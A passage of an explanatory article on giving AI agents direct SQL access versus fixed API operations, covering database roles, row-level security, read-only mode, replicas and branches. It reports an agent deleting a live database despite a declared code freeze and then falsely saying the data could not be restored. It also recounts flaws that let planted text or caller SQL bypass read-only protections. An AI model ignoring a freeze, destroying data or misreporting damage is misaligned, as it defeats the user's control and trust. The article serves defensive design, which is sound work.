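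  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM tickets t
                  WHERE t.customer_id = o.customer_id);
```

NOT EXISTS keeps a buyer only if no ticket has the same customer number. The query should take less than a second on tables of this size.

An agent that can only look up orders and tickets would have to read the whole orders table to find the buyers, which takes 100 hours under the limits suggested earlier. Looking up the tickets of 3,000 buyers at 100 requests an hour takes another 30 hours. The limits therefore slow down legitimate queries as much as they slow down a runaway agent.

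A programmer could add an operation for this question, but there are many others. If the shop knows ten yes-or-no facts about each customer, a question may require each fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible selections. One operation with ten optional filters would cover them all, but it might not cover the next question, such as who bought two lamps within a month. As programmers add more kinds of filter, the operation becomes a query language of its own, and the service has to assemble SQL from pieces, as the flawed code in Ghost and Plasmic did.

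Datadog Security Labs accepts part of this argument. Its *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) says that a traditional application should never run arbitrary SQL from its users, but that with agents "we often need more open-ended tools".

*Supporting Our AI Overlords*, by Liu and colleagues at Berkeley, goes further and proposes redesigning databases for agents that query freely. The paper argues that an agent starts without knowing what data a company holds or how it is organised, and makes up for this by trying many queries. In one experiment, the researchers gave two small models BIRD, a standard set of database questions. Allowing more attempts raised the success rate by 14 to 70 percent.

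Their proposed database would also help the agent, for example by estimating the resources a slow query would use before running it, or by explaining that a search for "CA" found nothing because the column spells out state names. Liu and colleagues simulated this help by adding hints to the prompt, which cut the average number of queries per task by 18 percent. An API with a few fixed operations would prevent most of this exploration. However, the paper is mainly about speed and efficiency, and anyone arguing for direct SQL must also address the harm an agent could do.

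### Roles and views

Databases have long had controls for this purpose. The most important is the role, an account with its own list of rights. In PostgreSQL, a new role cannot read or change other people's tables until somebody grants it permission. The shop could create a role called `analyst_agent` and give it only these rights:

```sql
CREATE VIEW support_contacts AS
SELECT DISTINCT customer_id FROM tickets;

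GRANT SELECT ON support_contacts TO analyst_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id, product) ON orders TO analyst_agent;
```

A view is a stored query that callers can use like a table. This one lists the customers who have filed a ticket but leaves out what they wrote. The agent can answer the question about the lamp using `support_contacts` instead of `tickets`, so hostile text in a ticket doesn't reach the model. If the agent sends the UPDATE that refunds every order, the database rejects it because the role doesn't have permission to change the table.

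A view also hides the layout of the tables behind it. If the support team reorganises its ticket tables, it can rewrite the view and leave the agent's queries unchanged. In 1998, Amazon's engineers wanted the same benefit from services.

Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius*, a database administrator's comment on the PocketOS deletion, recommends giving agents separate roles, as companies already do for people. Roles only help if developers use them, and developers often connect a new tool with the administrator's password instead because everything then works the first time.

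Rights to tables and columns also don't limit how many rows an agent can read. If `analyst_agent` can read the customer number on one order, it can read it on all 200,000. It can still combine the results of permitted queries to work out data it isn't allowed to read.

### Row-level security

With row-level security, a table's owner writes a policy, such as "show only tickets that are not confidential", and the database adds that condition to every query. PostgreSQL allows separate conditions for the rows a caller may see and the rows it may change.

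Administrators are exempt from these policies, as are roles with a special bypass right, such as the agent's role in the Supabase demonstration. A table's owner is normally exempt too but, unlike an administrator, can choose to be subject to them.

A policy can also make an answer wrong without causing an error. Suppose the agent queries `tickets` directly under the policy above, and 150 of the 400 lamp buyers with tickets filed only confidential ones. The policy hides those tickets, so the query counts these 150 buyers as having no tickets and returns 2,750 customers instead of 2,600. The shop then asks 150 people with serious complaints for a review. Any question containing "never" or "without" is open to this mistake.

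By default, PostgreSQL reads the tables behind a view with the rights of the view's owner. If the same role owns the `support_contacts` view and the tickets table, the view includes customers with confidential tickets but not the tickets themselves. The same default means that a carelessly written view can expose rows that a policy was supposed to hide.

Policies for individual customers can fail when an agent writes the SQL. Many applications connect all their customers through one database account and record the current customer's number in a connection setting that the policy reads. This works when a programmer has written all the SQL, but an agent that can run any statement can usually change the setting and so choose whose rows it sees. The shop needs to establish the customer's identity in a way the agent's SQL cannot alter, for example by giving each customer a separate role.

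### Filtering statements or refusing writes

*AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank JPMorganChase that turns questions into SQL. To stop an agent's SQL from changing data, the system blocks nine kinds of statement, including INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP, before they reach the database. The paper does not explain how the system recognises them.

A filter that simply searches for forbidden words will block harmless queries. "Replace" is on the list, but PostgreSQL has a function of that name that swaps characters in a query's output, for instance to remove the spaces from phone numbers. A filter that analyses the statement's grammar can tell the function from the forbidden command. With either filter, somebody has to think of every dangerous statement in advance, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of prohibitions.

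*SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) sets its database connection to read-only as soon as it opens, so PostgreSQL rejects any INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or DROP, however the model phrases it. This is better than filtering statements before they reach the database, because a filter has to predict what a statement will do, whereas the database has to work that out to run it.

Ijaz overstates the protection when he calls the read-only setting a "hard boundary". His sample code logs in as `postgres`, the usual name of PostgreSQL's administrator account, so if anything ended the read-only mode, the agent would have full administrator rights. In a PostgreSQL mailing list thread preserved as Hackorum's *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY* (2006), Michael Fuhr wrote that read-only transactions are convenient for preventing "oops" mistakes, but that withdrawing a role's rights is more secure because a role can turn off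 its own read-only setting.

Neither paper measured how well its protection works. Both tested accuracy on the BIRD benchmark, where Bogdanov and colleagues report 78.1 percent and Ijaz reports 49.0 percent, against 93 percent for human experts. The two scores are not comparable because Bogdanov and colleagues accepted answers that contained other values along with the right ones, whereas Ijaz required an exact match and withheld the benchmark's hints. Both used models that are now old. Still, no access control would have caught the wrong answers in either test, because a harmless query can count the wrong thing.

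Ijaz's program also treats an empty result as a failure and has the model rewrite the query, up to five times. In the question about the lamp, if every buyer had contacted support, the correct answer would be an empty list, but the program would still have the model rewrite the query. On BIRD, the repairs turned between 17 and 24 correct answers per model into wrong ones, and Ijaz attributes these mainly to correct queries that returned nothing.

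### How a read can change data

A statement that begins with SELECT can still change the database, because it can call a function, and a function can contain any statement its author chose. Suppose the support team has written one called `close_ticket`. The agent could then send this:

```sql
SELECT close_ticket(7701);
```

The query contains no word on the JPMorganChase list. A restricted role may not stop it either, because PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function unless somebody withdraws that right, and a function's author can make it run with the author's own rights. Read-only mode would stop this query, since the database would reject the update inside the function, but it would not stop a function that sends an email or contacts another system. The shop therefore needs both a restricted role and read-only mode, and it should also withdraw the agent's right to run functions the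 agent does not need.

According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* page, read-only mode "does not prevent all writes to disk". For example, a caller can still write to temporary tables, and a large sort may need disk space. These writes do not change the shop's records, but they can fill the disk.

#### The reference PostgreSQL server

Anthropic published a small MCP server for PostgreSQL in November 2024 as an example for other developers. It let an agent run any query in read-only mode. Datadog Security Labs found that the caller's SQL could end that mode and then make any change the database account was allowed to make.

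Another researcher had reported the flaw eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025, with a fix. Zed Industries patched its own version of the server the day it received the fix. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but the package that people download still had the flaw. In August, people were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

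Datadog recommends using a database account with restricted rights in any case, which would have prevented the unauthorised changes. However, several callers could share one connection, and restricted rights would not have stopped one of them from changing the connection's settings so that other callers' queries failed. The corrected version closes the connection after every query.

Amazon had similar trouble with its own PostgreSQL server for agents. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin of 4 September, reported that the server's list of forbidden SQL was incomplete, so planted text could lead to changes in data that was supposed to be read-only. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse flaw in the same component. If a company ran its own database and had given the agent's role administrator rights or another powerful permission, an attacker could run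 commands on the computer hosting the database while the server was in its default read-only mode.

Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws. The filter remains useful as a second defence, but in both bulletins AWS calls a database role with minimal permissions "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever SQL it receives. For read-only use, AWS advises granting only the right to connect and to read the tables the agent needs. It warns against connecting as an administrator, who can bypass row-level security, read stored credentials and disconnect other users.

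### Limits on time and rows

A harmless query can also make the database too slow for everyone else. Suppose the shop has 30,000 tickets and an agent forgets to say how orders and tickets belong together:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders, tickets;
```

The database pairs every order with every ticket, which makes 200,000 × 30,000 = 6 billion pairs. At 10 million pairs a second, the query takes ten minutes, and the shop's website shares the machine with it. If the agent concludes the query has failed and sends it again, two copies run at once.

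A row limit does not help, because the result is a single number. Ijaz's program returns at most 50 rows. This protects the program's memory and restricts how much data one query can reveal, but it does not limit how much work the database does. The limit can also mislead an agent. The list of lamp buyers has 2,600 names, and an agent that receives 50 of them may report that there are 50. The software should tell the agent whenever it has cut a result short.

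If the database stops any query after five seconds, the faulty count does little damage, but a legitimate report that needs a minute also fails. In PostgreSQL, a caller can change this time limit for its own connection, so a separate program should cancel queries that run too long. The shop also has to limit how many queries the agents run at once, since 50 four-second queries can slow the website as much as a single long query.

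### Copies and branches

The shop can avoid most of these problems by having the agent query a read replica, a second database that continually copies changes from the live one. A slow query on the replica does not slow the website. A PostgreSQL replica also rejects changes to its records, and an ordinary caller cannot switch this off, so it protects the data more reliably than a read-only setting on the connection. The replica may be a few seconds behind, which does not matter for a list of lamp buyers. It contains the same private data, so the agent still needs a restricted role.

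Agents that have to change data can work on a branch, a separate copy of the database that they can alter and then throw away. Copying all the data would be slow and take a lot of storage, so many systems use copy-on-write, where the branch shares the original's stored data and uses new space only for what changes. fn2, a company that built such a system for itself, reports that a branch takes about 300 milliseconds to create and that nine branches together used 454 MB of disk.

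Branches suit the way agents work. At Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must find a new crew for a delayed flight. It could try several rosters, each with dozens of updates, and show the results to a person, who chooses one.

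The shop could use a branch to prepare the 4,000 refunds for the faulty lamp. If the agent's UPDATE has no WHERE clause, the branch shows 200,000 changed rows and $12 million in refunds, but nobody has lost anything. The shop has to make sure the nightly payment program never reads the branch.

Moving a tested change to the live database is harder. Customers keep ordering while the agent works, so the shop cannot replace the live data with the branch. It has to run the tested statement again on data that may have changed, which is a reason to proceed in stages and check the number of rows each time. Branches from several agents may also conflict, which Liu and colleagues regard as an unsolved research problem.

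### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database because users had no separate copy for the agent to work on. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service where an agent writes the program a user describes. After nine days, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

According to SaaStr, the agent could write directly to the live data because Replit used a single database for both development and the published app. Lemkin had not expected this. He had announced a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent could still run any command, so the freeze depended entirely on the model following that instruction.

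The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described a rollback covering database changes. Neon, whose branches made this possible, says that Replit saved both code and data at every checkpoint. SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent's false answer might have led Lemkin to give up on data he could recover. People should check with the hosting company or its manual before believing an agent about damage it has done.

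A restricted role would not have suited this agent, because it has to create, change and delete tables to build an app. The sensible remedy was to give it a different database. Within days of the deletion, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that Replit would automatically separate development data from live data. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible.

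Replit now gives every app two databases. The agent can change the development database but not the live one, which it reads through a replica. Changes to table structure still reach the live database when the user publishes a new version. Replit first points out any that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. A user who approves without reading can still lose data. For example, if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the old column and its data.

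The separation took longer for some customers because, under the old system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin lost his data. The protection covers only databases that Replit manages. A developer who stores the password to an outside database among an app's secrets can expose that database to the same danger.

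Replit also now leaves the database unchanged during a rollback unless the user chooses to include it, and has a separate procedure for restoring a live database to an earlier point in time. Users can therefore undo a code change without accidentally erasing a day's orders, but they need to learn the database procedure before an emergency.

### Comparisons of the two designs

An obvious way to compare the two approaches is to give the same model the same tasks twice, once with fixed operations and once with SQL under database controls, and measure correct answers, cost and harmful actions. A search found no such comparison, although one may exist.

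The closest study, *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026), compared different ways to organise an agent that writes its own queries. It tested a general coding agent against specialised systems in which researchers had set the steps for turning a question into SQL. The tests used two benchmarks and three OpenAI models, from o3 (early 2025) to GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026).

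With o3, the specialised system was more accurate on one of the benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the general agent was clearly ahead on both. On the harder benchmark, which spreads the data over several databases, its accuracy rose by more than 35 percentage points between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the number of steps per question fell to about a quarter. (For the other benchmark, Patel and colleagues had to rebuild part of the specialised system themselves, because its full code was not public.)

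The drop in the number of steps weakens the prediction in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that wasteful queries will overwhelm databases. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia co-wrote both that paper and the newer one.

These results don't show that APIs hold agents back, though supporters of direct SQL could read them that way. A prescribed sequence of steps restricts how an agent works, whereas an API restricts what it can do to the data. An agent can plan freely and still have only `refund_order` for issuing refunds. Patel and colleagues also did not measure harm.

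One of their findings even favours fixed operations. More than 60 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures came from misreading the question, choosing the wrong table or measure, or matching the wrong records. This figure is approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol itself categorised the failures. The model usually wrote sound SQL but lacked knowledge that the company's staff have. An operation called `monthly_revenue` contains that knowledge, because the team that owns the figures has decided which table to use and whether to subtract refunds.

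Written notes can also supply some of it. When the agent studied 12 sample questions and wrote itself a short guide to the data, its accuracy on new questions rose by 19 points. Writing the guide took under three minutes and cost $1.09. A much longer guide to the structure of the tables cost $9.60 and slightly lowered accuracy. Such notes also go out of date when the tables change, and the agent will then make mistakes by following them.

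### Which tasks suit which design

The shop does not have to choose one design for everything:

| Task | Design | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refund an order or change an address | Fixed operation | The service checks each request against the stored record |
| Tell a customer where a parcel is | Fixed operation | The token covers only that customer |
| Explore sales and returns for staff | SQL | A role limited to a few views, on a replica with a time limit |
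| Build or test an app | SQL with full rights | A separate database with invented customers |
| Correct thousands of records once | SQL, tried out on a branch | A person checks the result, then the shop applies it in stages |

Fixed operations suit changes because the shop makes the same few kinds of change all day, so each operation is worth programming. Database rights are also too coarse to control these changes. A role with the right to update the refunded column can put any amount in any row, within the table's constraints. PostgreSQL can restrict such a role to running a stored function that checks each refund, but that function is itself a fixed operation inside the database.

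Letting agents write SQL works well for staff who ask new questions every day and know enough to notice a strange answer. It is a poor fit for customers, because they may be hostile, they usually ask about the same few things, and one mistake in a database policy could show them another customer's orders.

Common questions can also be moved from agent-written SQL to the API. If a programmer sees in the log that employees ask every week which customers bought a product but did not contact support, the programmer can check the agent's SQL once, replace the word "lamp" with a placeholder and publish the query as an API operation. The same query then runs every time, and agents that aren't allowed to write SQL can use it too.
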